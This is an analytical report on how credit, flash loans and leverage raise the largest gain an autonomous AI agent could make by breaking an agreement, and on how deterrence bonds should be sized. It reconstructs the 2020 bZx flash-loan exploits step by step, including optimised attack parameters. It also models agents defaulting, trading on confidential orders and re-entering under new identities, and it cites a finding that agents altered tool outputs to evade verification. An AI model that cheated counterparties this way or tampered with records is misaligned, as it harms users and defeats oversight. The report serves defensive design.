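# Credit and leverage available to autonomous AI agents, and the largest gain an agent could make with them

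## Credit, leverage and the largest gain an agent could make

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including payments, without a human approving each one. Some agents control cryptocurrency wallets. An agent with a wallet can spend the money in it, borrow more, or take a leveraged position, which is a position larger than the money the agent has put into it. Some services let agents do this without checking who they are or whom they work for.

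People who rely on an autonomous agent often can't count on a court to enforce its agreements, since the other side may be anonymous and the agent is not a legal person. One alternative is a bond, which is a set of assets that the agent posts in advance and forfeits if a checker finds that it broke the agreement. The bond must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable, so whoever sets it needs to estimate the largest gain the agent could make by cheating. An estimate based only on the agent's own assets can be far too low, because the agent may also be able to borrow. An agent that owns $1,000 and can borrow $1 million for a few seconds controls $1,001,000 for those seconds, and the gain from some breaches is proportional to the money used.

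### Wallets, smart contracts and stablecoins

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that a group of computers maintain and agree on, with no single company in charge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, identifies the features relevant to AI: transactions are irreversible, anyone can create an account and move funds without registration or identification, and programs can set the rules of settlement.

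Those programs are smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money and release it when a coded condition is met, such as a borrower repaying before a deadline. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that a smart contract cannot by itself determine whether a malicious web page manipulated an agent, or whether a data service delivered anything of economic value. When an agreement depends on questions like these, somebody outside the contract has to judge whether the agent broke it, and will miss some cases.

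Whoever holds a wallet's private key can sign transactions for the account. Software can hold a key as well as a person can, so an agent needs only the key to control a wallet. Because the key gives access to everything in the account, Gong argues for wallets that delegate limited authority, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved counterparties and a way to revoke access.

Several companies now sell something of this sort. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, offers Agentic Wallets, which keep the private keys in protected hardware, separate from the agent's language model, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*. Users can cap what the agent spends in a session, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds. The payments firm Wirex goes further with its Navoka agent, which has a bank account number, a debit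 card and crypto wallets of its own. The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* describes limits that the user sets and the agent cannot modify. Visa's experimental agent wallet is more cautious still: by default the software asks its owner before every payment, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*. (With that default left on, it falls short of the definition of an agent above.)

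Such caps help anyone setting the size of a bond, because they limit what can leave the wallet. But an agent can sometimes command more than the caps allow, because borrowed money may pass through a smart contract without resting in the wallet. A cap on the balance or on daily spending then restricts little of that money, and a list of approved contracts is the better control.

Agents usually pay in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep them at the value of a currency, most often the US dollar. By mid-2025, more than 250 stablecoins worth over $300 billion in total were in circulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Action Task Force released report on regulatory recommendations for stablecoins* (2026). This makes gains easier to estimate, because the proceeds of a breach are in tokens that are close to dollars.

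Collateral is easy to confuse with a bond. Both typically sit in a smart contract, and the owner can lose either one. Collateral consists of assets that a borrower posts and that the lender may take if the debt is not covered, so its size depends on the debt. A bond secures a promise, so its size should depend on how much the owner could gain by breaking that promise.

### Where the identity checks sit

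In conventional finance, a software agent cannot simply become a counterparty. Gong lists the obstacles, which include account opening, identity and money-laundering screening, and the allocation of liability. Financial firms call the check that establishes a customer's identity KYC ("know your customer"). Decentralised finance (DeFi), the lending and trading services that run on smart contracts, has no such barriers, so an address controlled by software can deal with a protocol directly. These protocols are permissionless, meaning that any wallet address can use them and the protocol itself requires no application or identity check.

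The checks therefore happen mostly where crypto meets ordinary money, at exchanges, card issuers and banks. In Visa's wallet, for example, the owner verifies an agent by adding a US Visa card, and one card can cover up to 25 agents, so all of them can depend on a card issuer's single check of one person. Transfers between two wallets whose holders keep their own keys may not be checked at all. *FATF Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets*, a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), identifies these transfers as the main weakness because they involve no regulated intermediary.

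Regulators have noticed the gap but have not closed it. In July 2026, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, found that 132 of 142 reporting jurisdictions had not implemented its standards for the DeFi services that fall under them. Two had licensed or registered any such service, according to The Tribune's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals*. The standards apply where a person or company has control or sufficient influence over a service, and truly decentralised services fall outside them, according to Unlock Blockchain. Some developers want to apply identity checks to the agent instead. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a "Know Your Agent" process that produces a token combining verified identity claims with payment information, which the agent can present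 to a service it has never used before.

An identity check lets a lender pursue a borrower who defaults. Permissionless lending services don't check identity, so their designers have to protect lenders by demanding collateral or by requiring repayment within the same transaction.

### The agent and its operator

The operator is the person or company that deploys an agent and may answer for its debts. In Gong's account, the law does not need to treat the agent as a person, because the human or institution that delegates to it remains responsible. But *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Unless an exception applies, a customer who pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400.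 Bonds are not yet common. In most current deployments, the user pays up front and bears the remaining risk, according to *Quantifying Trust* (2026).

The operator may also be impossible to find. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns more business as its reputation grows and can at any moment take the money entrusted to it and start again from a penalised position. If a new identity is easy to get and reputation grows back quickly, the threat of losing the old reputation does little to deter theft. They propose a stake that the agent loses for misconduct, but note that a larger stake also makes honest operation more expensive.

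A bond may deter the operator without deterring the agent. In Hua and colleagues' design, the operator (which they call the provider) funds an escrow, and a harmed user collects from it when a verifier confirms a violation. This gives the operator a reason to build and supervise the agent well, but whether the agent's own choices respond to the money at stake depends on what its training and instructions have made it pursue. The deterrence condition below assumes that a single decision-maker collects the gain and suffers the loss. It fits an operator who deploys an agent to cheat, or an agent that pursues profit with its own wallet, but it is a poor fit for an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

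### The deterrence condition

Weighing an expected penalty against the gain from an offence goes back to the economist Gary Becker, as *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) notes. Let G be the gain from breaking the agreement, over and above what honest conduct would have earned. Let B be the bond, and let p be the probability that a checker catches the breach and the bond is lost. If the cheat keeps G either way, cheating yields G − pB on average. A risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average sum, therefore has nothing to gain from cheating when

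pB ≥ G, or equivalently B ≥ G/p.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026), a design for penalising false claims in supply chains, derives this condition (with a strict inequality) and a weaker one for cases where detection reverses the gain. In those cases the cheat gets G only if undetected, so the average gain is (1 − p)G − pB and the bond need only exceed (1 − p)G/p. The two minimum bonds differ by exactly G, which matters most when detection is likely. For a gain of $1,000 and p = 0.9, the bond must exceed about $1,111 if the cheat keeps the money when caught and $111 if not. At p = 0.5 the figures are $2,000 and $1,000. Cochinescu recommends designing for the higher figure wherever nobody can claw the gain back. Blockchain payments are a clear example because they are irreversible.

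The result then depends on p and G, and p varies with the kind of attack and the level of checking. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, lists a separate probability for each combination. For agents that manipulate timing, it runs from roughly zero to 0.67 with timeout detection and above 0.90 where checkers can see latency. If p is zero, no bond is large enough to deter the attack.

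Hua and colleagues' system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the benchmark runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record authorisations explicitly. At those rates, a bond would have to be about 1.57 and 1.25 times the gain, respectively. The rates probably overstate how often a strategic cheat would be caught, because the benchmarks record ordinary misbehaviour and a user still has to notice the harm and file a claim. Hua and colleagues also exclude attacks on the recording itself, although they cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into a break-in by OpenAI agents at the platform Hugging Face. That investigation found agents altering what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

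The condition also treats the breach as a single event. Cochinescu observes that risk aversion and repeated dealings strengthen deterrence, though Gatta and colleagues would add that repetition helps only if the agent keeps the same identity. But deterrence is harder when a breach keeps producing gains. According to *When One Leak Pays Forever*, if an agent leaks a secret that others can reuse for T periods, the gain to be deterred grows by a factor of T.

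In the insurance scheme of Hua and colleagues, a bond can easily bear no relation to G, because the operator chooses the payout when it registers a promise. In their example, an email assistant's operator sets a payout of 0.1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) per violation and deposits a reserve of 1 ETH. The contract requires a positive payout and a reserve that covers at least one, and it pays at most once per promise in each session. The penalty for breaking a payment promise is therefore the same whether $50 or $50,000 is lost. That may do no harm while the agent's own balance is small and fixed, but credit can increase the amount it has to spend.

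### Three ways credit raises the gain

Credit can raise G in three ways. The agent can use it as working capital that it is certain to repay, use it to take a larger position while risking only its own stake, or keep the money and not repay it. The cases below are classified by these three ways, and a case can fall under more than one. They are flash loans, lending pools, perpetual futures, agent payments with small credit lines, credit granted to the operator, and exploit tests in which the agent is given its capital.

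Take working capital. The purest form is the flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction, or else the loan never takes effect. Suppose a breach pays 5% on whatever money the agent puts through it, all inside one transaction. With $1,000 of its own the agent makes $50, and at p = 0.5 a bond of $100 deters it. Add a flash loan of $1 million for a fee of $500, and the gain is $49,550. The bond has to be $99,100, for an agent that still owns only $1,000 and very likely cannot post it. The lender loses nothing, and the whole loss falls on whoever was on the other side of the breach. (The 5% cannot hold at every size, because the money on the other side runs out.)

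An agent can take a leveraged position without receiving any borrowed money. It posts margin and gains or loses on a larger sum, for example through a perpetual future, a contract without expiry that pays the change in an asset's price. An agent might promise to keep a client's large order confidential, knowing that the order will raise a token's price by 5%. If it breaks the promise and trades with $1,000, it earns $50. If it uses the $1,000 as margin for a $10,000 position, it earns $500, so the bond needed to deter it is ten times as large.

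An agent that knows nothing about where the price is going can also profit on average, because it can lose no more than its margin. Suppose the price is equally likely to jump up or down by 20%. The $10,000 position gains or loses $2,000, but the agent has only $1,000 to lose, so on average it comes out $500 ahead before fees. If the price falls, the exchange or other traders absorb the other $1,000 of the loss. Exchanges guard against this with liquidation, the forced closing of a position when its remaining margin falls too low. Liquidation removes most of the agent's advantage when the price falls gradually, so the advantage comes mainly from sudden jumps.

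An agent can gain by not repaying a loan, which requires neither a market opportunity nor inside knowledge. If it draws $1,000 on an unsecured credit line and disappears, it gains $1,000 and the lender loses it. Collateral removes most of the incentive to default. A borrower who defaults on an $800 debt backed by $1,000 of collateral loses $200. Defaulting is profitable only when the collateral is worth less than the debt, and the gain is the difference, so $100 if the collateral has fallen to $700.

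For an agent with no assets to post, *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using reputation as collateral, which would be damaged if the agent defaulted. The model of Gatta and colleagues suggests that this arrangement is fragile when the borrower can return under a new name. The model also shows why p needs care here. A lender will nearly always notice a missed repayment, but can do little about it without a bond to seize or an operator to pursue.

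Unpaid debt can also undermine the bond. If an agent borrows the money for its bond and then defaults on the loan, the lender bears the loss when the bond is forfeited. The contract still holds the full B in escrow, but the agent loses almost nothing, so the bond does not deter it even when pB ≥ G.

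## Flash loans in the bZx attacks of February 2020

A borrower cannot default on a flash loan, so a lender can offer one to anybody, but the money can still do damage before it is repaid. In February 2020, two attacks three days apart used flash loans to take about $350,000 and then about $635,000 from people who had lent money through bZx, a lending and margin-trading protocol on Ethereum. Transaction fees were less than $150 for each attack. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs both attacks from public blockchain records.

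### All or nothing

An Ethereum transaction is a list of instructions that either all take effect or none do, a property called atomicity. A smart contract can cancel the whole transaction by raising an error when a condition in its code isn't met. The network then discards every change the transaction made, but the sender still pays the network's processing fee, known as gas.

A flash loan puts the lending and the repayment inside one such unit. On Aave, a large lending protocol, the steps run as follows, according to Aave's documentation:

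1. The borrower's contract requests a sum from Aave's pool.
2. The pool transfers the tokens and then calls the borrower's code.
3. That code does whatever the borrower wrote it to do, such as trading on an exchange or paying off another debt.
4. The pool collects the sum plus a fee from the borrower's contract.
5. If the money is not there, the whole transaction reverts.

After a revert, the blockchain records the tokens as never having left the pool. No debt can be left unpaid, so the lender needs neither collateral nor the borrower's name. The lender's code checks only that the money came back. Anyone who can pay the transaction fee, typically a few dollars in 2020, can therefore borrow the entire pool, as Qin and colleagues point out. An AI agent with a wallet can borrow on the same terms as a trading firm. The lender's only remaining risk is a bug in its own contract.

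Aave allows one exception. A borrower who has enough collateral, or permission to borrow against another user's, can leave the sum outstanding as an ordinary secured loan.

Atomicity also protects the borrower. Nobody else can trade between the transaction's steps, so the borrower can work out the result in advance and cancel if it is unsatisfactory. According to *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025), a Bank of Canada staff paper, the idea of flash loans dates from 2018, and the first one on Aave, on 17 January 2020, was for $33.10. Less than a month later somebody borrowed 10,000 ETH, then worth over $2.6 million. By 2024 the yearly total exceeded $2 trillion, across some 10 million loans on the eleven blockchains Mandin studied. More than three quarters of loans since 2020 funded arbitrage, which means buying a token on one exchange and selling it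 on another where the price is higher. The median arbitrage loan was around $100 or less, while loans used in known exploits averaged millions of dollars.

### How a large trade moves a price

Both attacks relied on the way Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, sets its prices. At the time, each Uniswap pool held two tokens, and every trade had to leave the product of the two amounts unchanged, ignoring fees. Qin and colleagues give the example of a pool with 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a token meant to track the price of bitcoin, so the starting price is 1 ETH per WBTC. A trader who pays in 10 ETH doubles the ETH side, so the WBTC side must halve, and the trader receives 5 WBTC at an average of 2 ETH each. The pool now holds 20 ETH and 5 WBTC, which makes the new price 4 ETH per WBTC.

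The pool's price has moved because the pool is small relative to the trade, but the value of bitcoin has not changed. The price will stay wrong until someone trades the other way, and any other protocol that trades or lends at that price before then does so on bad terms.

### 15 February: a margin trade at three times the market price

The first attacker took a flash loan from dYdX, a trading protocol that then charged almost no interest on such loans (a ten-millionth of one ETH). The attacker's holdings changed as follows during the transaction.

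| Step | ETH in hand | WBTC in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow 10,000 ETH from dYdX | 10,000.00 | 0 |
| Deposit 5,500 ETH at Compound, a lending protocol, and borrow 112 WBTC | 4,500.00 | 112 |
| Post 1,300 ETH at bZx as margin for a bet against ETH | 3,200.00 | 112 |
| Sell the 112 WBTC on Uniswap | 10,071.41 | 0 |
| Repay dYdX | 71.41 | 0 |

The damage happened in the third step. The attacker requested fivefold leverage, so bZx added 4,337.62 ETH of its lenders' money to the margin and exchanged the total, 5,637.62 ETH, for WBTC on Uniswap. The Uniswap pool held only 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC, so bZx received just 51.35 WBTC at 109.79 ETH each, up from a price of 36.55 ETH just before the trade. The trade left little WBTC in the pool and sharply raised its price, and the attacker then sold 112 borrowed WBTC into the pool at an average of 61.35 ETH.

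Only 71.41 ETH of profit existed when the transaction ended. The rest was at Compound, where a debt of 112 WBTC stood against 5,500 ETH of collateral. Over the next two days the attacker bought 112 WBTC in small lots for 4,377.72 ETH, repaid Compound and took the collateral back. Total profit was 1,193.69 ETH, about 94% of it realised after the flash loan was over. During those two days the attacker carried real price risk, and had WBTC risen above 49.10 ETH, redeeming the collateral would have cost more than it was worth. (The dollar figure is loose. At the ETH price that the paper quotes, $264.71, the profit comes to about $316,000 and not $350,000, so the amounts in ETH are the safer ones to use.)

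bZx's lenders had put in 4,337.62 ETH and were left with WBTC worth about 2,007 ETH. They lost 2,330.86 ETH, nearly twice what the attacker gained. Most of the difference was sitting in the Uniswap pool, which the attacker's sale had left quoting WBTC at 11.50 ETH, far too low. The next trader to notice could make about 26.89 WBTC by correcting the price. A bond sized to deter this attacker would therefore have been too small to compensate the victims.

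The attacker used credit in all three of the ways it can raise a gain. The flash loan provided working capital, and the margin trade was a leveraged position. The attacker then abandoned a margin account that owed far more than it held, giving up 1,300 ETH of margin but still making a large profit.

bZx's code did contain a check that should have rejected a position with negative equity, but the code failed to invoke it properly. Was that a coding error or a badly designed product? *Clockwork Finance*, a study of how to measure the economic security of smart contracts, treats the case as an example of how hard the line is to draw: *Clockwork Finance* (2023) recounts how the insurer Nexus Mutual, which covered coding errors in bZx but not flaws in its design, debated the matter and in the end paid the insured users. A bond that the agent forfeits for "exploiting a bug" would invite the same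 argument.

### 18 February: a stablecoin that looked worth $2.50

The second attack was shorter and needed no follow-up. bZx lent ETH against sUSD, a stablecoin from the Synthetix protocol, so it needed a price for sUSD. A source that supplies a smart contract with such data is called an oracle. bZx used the current prices on Uniswap and on Kyber, another exchange, as its oracle, and both markets in sUSD were thin.

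The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH, this time from bZx itself, and spent 540 ETH on Uniswap and 360 ETH on Kyber buying sUSD. These purchases moved the rate from the market level of 268.30 sUSD per ETH to about 106 and 108 on the two exchanges, so bZx valued each sUSD at about two and a half times as much as before. The attacker then spent another 3,517.86 ETH buying sUSD from Synthetix, where the price had not moved, deposited all 1,099,841 sUSD at bZx and borrowed 6,799.27 ETH against it.

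At the market rate, that collateral was worth about 4,099 ETH. bZx required collateral worth 150% of the debt, so at that rate it would have lent about 2,733 ETH, but it lent 6,799. With the 3,082.14 ETH left over from the flash loan, the attacker held 9,881.41 ETH. The attacker repaid the 7,500 ETH flash loan, kept 2,381.41 ETH, and left the bZx loan unpaid because it exceeded the value of the collateral.

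The lenders lost about 2,700 ETH, some 319 ETH more than the attacker gained. The difference is exactly what the attacker overpaid for sUSD on the two distorted exchanges.

### What better parameters would have earned

Because nobody can interfere partway through a transaction, an attacker who knows the current state of the blockchain can calculate the outcome of every step beforehand. Qin and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. Let S₀ be the starting state and pᵢ the amount the attacker commits at step i. Each step produces a new state by a known rule,

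Sᵢ = Tᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁; pᵢ),

and the problem is to choose p₁, …, p_N so as to maximise the attacker's gain between S₀ and S_N, provided that no balance goes negative, no protocol's limit is exceeded and the flash loan gets repaid. For the two attacks a standard solver found the best amounts in about 6 and 13 milliseconds on average.

In the first attack, the attacker used 5,500 ETH as collateral at Compound and 1,300 ETH as margin, which the model estimates yielded a profit of 1,171.70 ETH. With 2,470.08 ETH of collateral and 1,456.23 ETH of margin, the modeled profit rises to 2,778.94 ETH ($829,500 by the paper's conversion), or 2.37 times as much. In a test on a copy of the blockchain, the trade worked only with the margin reduced to 1,344 ETH. The flash loan transaction alone then earned 1,958.01 ETH, compared with 71.41 ETH in the original attack. The test did not include the later repayment of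 the Compound loan.

For the second attack, the model's best profit is 6,323.93 ETH, and a run on a copy of the blockchain yielded 6,262.28 ETH. But that transaction needed more computation than an Ethereum block allowed in February 2020. A smaller version that fit earned 4,167.01 ETH, 1.75 times the original attack's profit. The paper's headline figure of $1.1 million matches this smaller version, since at the quoted price of $282.91 per ETH, 4,167 ETH is about $1.18 million and 6,324 ETH is about $1.79 million.

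The size of the flash loan did not limit the profit in either attack. An improved version of the first attack would have used 3,926 ETH, well below the 6,800 ETH the attacker used. Its larger margin position would have drawn all 4,858.74 ETH that bZx had available for such trades. In the second attack, the attacker bought all the sUSD that Synthetix would sell at the fixed price. Qin and colleagues conclude that extra capital would not have raised the return on either attack, because the intermediate markets were too shallow.

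This changes what somebody setting a bond has to measure. Where flash loans are available and the whole breach fits in one transaction, the agent's own wealth says almost nothing about its largest gain. The better guide is how much money sits in the contracts that the breach can reach, and how much the markets on the way can absorb. The calculation also has a limited scope. The optimiser tunes an attack that someone has already thought of, each step has to be modelled by hand, and the number of possible sequences explodes as steps are added. (Finding the sequence is the part that AI agents take on in the exploit tests described later.)

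### What does not fit in one transaction

Most uses of borrowed money take longer than a flash loan lasts. An agent that trades on a client's confidential order, as in the earlier example, profits only once the order has moved the price, and by then a flash loan would have had to be repaid. Leveraged bets on price movements also need margin that can stay in place for minutes or days.

Flash loans cannot fund sandwich trades either. In a sandwich, a trader spots a large pending order, buys just before it and sells just after it, profiting from the price rise that order causes. The purchase and the sale are separate transactions, and a flash loan taken out for the purchase would have to be repaid before the sale, as Weintraub, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2022) note in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*. The same traders do use flash loans for arbitrage and for liquidating other people's loans, both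 of which fit in one transaction.

An agent cannot use a flash loan alone to buy anything off the blockchain, such as computing time or data. The seller needs to keep the payment, but the loan must be repaid before the transaction ends. Unless the agent repays it with other money within the same transaction, the payment never takes effect. An agent also cannot fund a bond with a flash loan, because the bond must stay in escrow after the transaction ends.

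A flash loan can, however, set up a position that outlasts it, such as the first attacker's loan from Compound, as long as something else repays the flash lender before the transaction ends. Borrowers can also exploit contracts that check a wallet's holdings only at a single instant. *Clockwork Finance* describes a case from 2022, when the issuers of a new token, ApeCoin, gave it away to owners of certain digital collectibles. A trader used a flash loan to obtain some of the collectibles, claimed the tokens and returned the collectibles in one transaction, gaining about $1.1 million. Borrowed tokens can swing votes in the same way, so *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes time-weighted counts of voters' holdings. A service would have the same weakness if it judged an agent's standing by the balance in the agent's wallet at that moment.

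### Lenders, fees and sizes in 2025 and 2026

Flash loans have become cheaper since the attacks. Aave charged 0.09% in 2020, and the standard fee in its current version, V3, is 0.05%, or $500 per $1 million, as in the earlier example. Users who vote on the protocol's rules can change this fee. Morpho, a rival lending protocol, charges nothing, and its borrowers can draw on the money in all of its markets at once, according to Morpho's *Flash Loans*. A fee table from Enso, a company whose software routes transactions between protocols, also lists Dolomite at zero and Uniswap V3 at 0.05%, 0.3% or 1%, depending on the pool.

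Borrowers have paid even less in practice. Mandin counts about $90 million in fees on more than $3 trillion of loans up to January 2025, or about 0.003%, and 18 of the 93 lenders never charged a fee. Lending this way costs the protocol nothing extra, because the money is returned before anyone could have used it for something else. Gas mostly cost cents, though that average covers many cheap blockchains as well as Ethereum. An estimate of the largest gain can reasonably set the cost of a flash loan to zero.

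An ordinary flash loan cannot exceed the amount of that token in the lender's pool. Eco, a stablecoin company, cites totals from the data site DeFiLlama for 24 May 2026 of $14.6 billion in Aave V3, $11.8 billion in Morpho and $3.5 billion in Spark, whose flash loans work much like Aave's. By August, Eco's *Best DeFi Lending Platforms 2026* put Aave's holdings on Ethereum alone at $12.5 billion. These totals are upper limits on loan size. They combine all tokens, and the May figure for Aave may also combine several blockchains, while a flash loan exists on just one. But a borrower can take several tokens in the same transaction.

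A flash mint is a type of flash loan that is not limited by the size of a pool, because the issuer of a token creates new units for the length of the transaction and destroys them at the end. MakerDAO, which issues the stablecoin Dai, offers flash mints without a fee, up to a cap that its governance sets. Flash mints are rare, making up about 4,000 of the nearly 24 million loans in Mandin's data.

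Borrowing takes some skill, because the borrower has to write a contract that receives the money and repays it. *EIP-3156* (Cuesta Cañada, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a common interface so that one such contract could work with many lenders. Mandin concludes from the technical demands that the users are highly sophisticated. The skill required was a real barrier for people in 2025, but it is presumably a lower one for an agent that writes code.

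### Defences against false prices

A sufficiently rich attacker could have done all of this to bZx without borrowing, so restricting only flash loans would leave the weakness in place. Qin and colleagues suggest several such restrictions. For example, exchanges might refuse coins that were not in the sender's account one block earlier. They acknowledge that these measures are not foolproof and would hamper normal use. More practically, they suggest that an exchange should not let a single transaction push the price it pays more than 100% away from the starting price, a limit that bZx's purchase on 15 February exceeded at 200%.

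A lender can prevent the second kind of attack by choosing a better oracle, such as one that takes prices from outside the exchange. Chainlink, the best-known provider, publishes prices in its own transactions, so a purchase on Uniswap cannot change them within the attacker's transaction. An anonymous dashboard, Lending Intelligence Terminal, lists Chainlink as the source for most of the main assets on Aave V3 and Spark. A lender that uses an outside provider depends on it to be honest and prompt. If a token trades mainly in one small pool, no outside source can provide a much better price.

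Another option is to average the exchange's own price over time. If the price was pᵢ for tᵢ seconds, the average over a window of T seconds is (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …)/T. A price that an attacker distorts and uses inside one transaction has lasted zero seconds, so it has zero weight. With this average, bZx would have valued the sUSD on 18 February at about 268 sUSD per ETH and lent about 2,733 ETH. The attacker could not have repaid the flash loan, and the transaction would have reverted.

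To shift the average, an attacker has to keep the price wrong after the transaction ends, while other traders profit from correcting it. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so one block is 1/150 of a 30-minute window. Raising the average by 10% within a single block would require a price 16 times the correct one. That is expensive in a busy market but may be affordable in a pool that holds very little. Raising the average is much easier for someone who can hold the price up for several minutes.

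Average prices also lag behind real price changes. If a token suddenly loses 20% of its value, a 30-minute average taken five minutes later has fallen by only about 3%. A lender using that average would still accept the token as collateral at nearly the old price, which would give borrowers a reason to deposit it. A longer window makes manipulation harder but increases the lag.

Time-averaged prices alone would not have stopped the 15 February attack, because bZx traded at the bad price rather than only using it as a reference. bZx would also have had to compare the price it was about to pay with the average and reject the trade if the two were too far apart. *Clockwork Finance* notes that a contract cannot determine during a transaction whether a price reflects the market outside that transaction.

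The same work shows that an attack on an oracle does not always need a loan. It models a hypothetical case in which MakerDAO took its prices from Uniswap V2, an oracle it did not use. In that case, the producers of 20 blocks could have taken a total of $542,827 by reordering other people's transactions and then liquidating the loans that appeared undercollateralized.

It is hard to say how much the defences have helped overall. Losses from flash loan attacks had already passed $100 million when Qin and colleagues finished their paper, and in 2025 Mandin still named price oracle manipulation as the most common kind of such attack. More than 13% of the loans in Mandin's data fit no known use. Their average size is close to that of loans in documented exploits, and Mandin suspects that many of them were unreported exploits.

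## Borrowing from a lending pool on Aave

An agent that needs money for longer than one transaction has to give the lender security. On Aave, which also offers flash loans, any wallet can take a loan that stays open as long as its collateral covers it. In *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Chiu and Danisman (2026) attribute this reliance on collateral to borrowers' anonymity.

Some apps built on Aave do check identity. In November 2026 Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, opened a savings app to the public. According to The Block's *Aave Labs publicly launches savings app as balances top $63 million* (2026), the app offers its advertised rates to verified users and connects to bank accounts through licensed firms. The savers' money goes into Aave's lending markets, where a borrower still needs only a wallet and collateral.

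The borrower can be software. MetaMask's *Lend and borrow with Aave V3* explains how an agent can use the company's Agent Wallet to deposit, borrow and repay. Aave publishes *Skills*, a set of short procedures written for AI models.

### Deposits and interest

Aave keeps a shared pool for each token. Depositors receive aTokens as receipts. These grow with interest, and depositors can normally exchange them for the original token at any time. Borrowers draw from the pool and pay interest into it.

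The interest rate depends on utilisation, the share of deposits that borrowers have taken. When utilisation rises, a formula raises the rate, which attracts deposits and discourages new loans. In Chiu and Danisman's data, which cover Aave V3 on Ethereum from January 2023 to May 2025, borrowers had taken 83% of the deposits of USDC, a stablecoin, and depositors earned 5.46% a year. For wstETH, a token that represents ETH earning staking rewards, the figures were 5% and 0.03%. Since the interest on wstETH is negligible, people presumably deposit it to borrow against it.

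Utilisation also limits what anyone can take out. If borrowers have drawn 95% of a pool, depositors who want to withdraw and new borrowers have to share the remaining 5%.

Aave's markets held $16.36 billion on 10 November 2026, with $11.89 billion in outstanding loans, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). The data site DefiLlama leaves borrowed coins out of such totals, so that money borrowed from a pool and deposited again is not counted more than once. If the EconoTimes figure follows that convention, depositors had supplied about $28.3 billion and borrowers had taken 42% of it. Most of this is in V3. Loans on the newer V4 passed $700 million on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Active Loans Surpass $700 Million* (2026).

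### How much a borrower can draw, and when the loan ends

People who hold Aave's governance token vote on two percentages for each kind of collateral. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) limits new borrowing. At an LTV of 75%, Aave lets a user borrow 0.75 ETH worth of another token for every 1 ETH deposited. The liquidation threshold is slightly higher and determines when other people may start closing the loan. The health factor measures how close a loan is to that point:

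H = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) / debt

Aave's *Health Factor* gives the example of a user who deposits $10,000 of ETH with a threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000, so the health factor is H = 8,000/6,000 = 1.333. The collateral can lose a fraction 1 − 1/H of its value, here 25%, before H falls to 1. Interest adds to the debt, so H declines slowly even when prices don't move.

Once H is below 1, anyone may repay up to half of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Below 0.95, they may repay all of it. Suppose ETH falls by 26% in Aave's example and the bonus is 5%. The collateral is then worth $7,400 and H is 0.987. A liquidator repays $3,000 and takes $3,150 of ETH. The borrower is left with $4,250 of ETH and a debt of $3,000, which raises H to 1.13. The liquidation costs the borrower $150.

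Chiu and Danisman found no bad debt on Aave V3 on Ethereum in 2024, while an average of 0.59% of loans at the five largest US banks were in default. In August 2024, during the biggest wave of liquidations in their data, liquidators closed $258 million of positions, and borrowers paid about $14 million in liquidation fees.

Liquidation can fail to repay a loan in full when a price jumps or too few people are willing to trade. In November 2022 a trader on Aave V2, an older version, disclosed a $63 million bet against CRV, the token of the Curve exchange. The price rebounded, and the liquidation left $1.3 million unpaid, which Aave covered from its treasury and insurance fund. According to Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*, losses now fall first on users who volunteer to stake their aTokens in a system named Umbrella in return for rewards.

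The gap between the LTV and the threshold is the safety margin for somebody who borrows the maximum, and it can be narrow. Wright (2026), in *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*, reports a September proposal to raise the LTV of two bitcoin-backed tokens to 81%. At the maximum loan, a price fall of 4.7% would then be enough to make the loan eligible for liquidation, compared with 6.4% before. (These figures imply a threshold of about 85%.)

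### No new wealth, but leverage

Borrowing less than the value of the collateral does not make an agent richer. An agent with $10,000 of ETH that borrows $8,000 has $18,000 of assets and $8,000 of debt, so its equity (assets minus debts) is still $10,000. The loan also gives it less cash than selling the ETH for $10,000 would. So if a breach pays 5% on the cash the agent puts in, borrowing from the pool does not increase the largest gain it could make.

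But the agent can buy more ETH with the loan, deposit that ETH and borrow again. At an LTV of 80%, ignoring fees, the amounts change as follows.

| Round | New loan | Total deposits | Total debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $8,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $6,400 | $24,400 | $14,400 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $5,120 | $29,520 | $19,520 | $10,000 |
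| Limit | – | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

Each loan is 80% of the previous one. With starting wealth W and a loan-to-value ratio L, total deposits after n rounds are W(1 − Lⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − L), which approaches W/(1 − L). The highest possible leverage is therefore 1/(1 − L), or five times at 80%.

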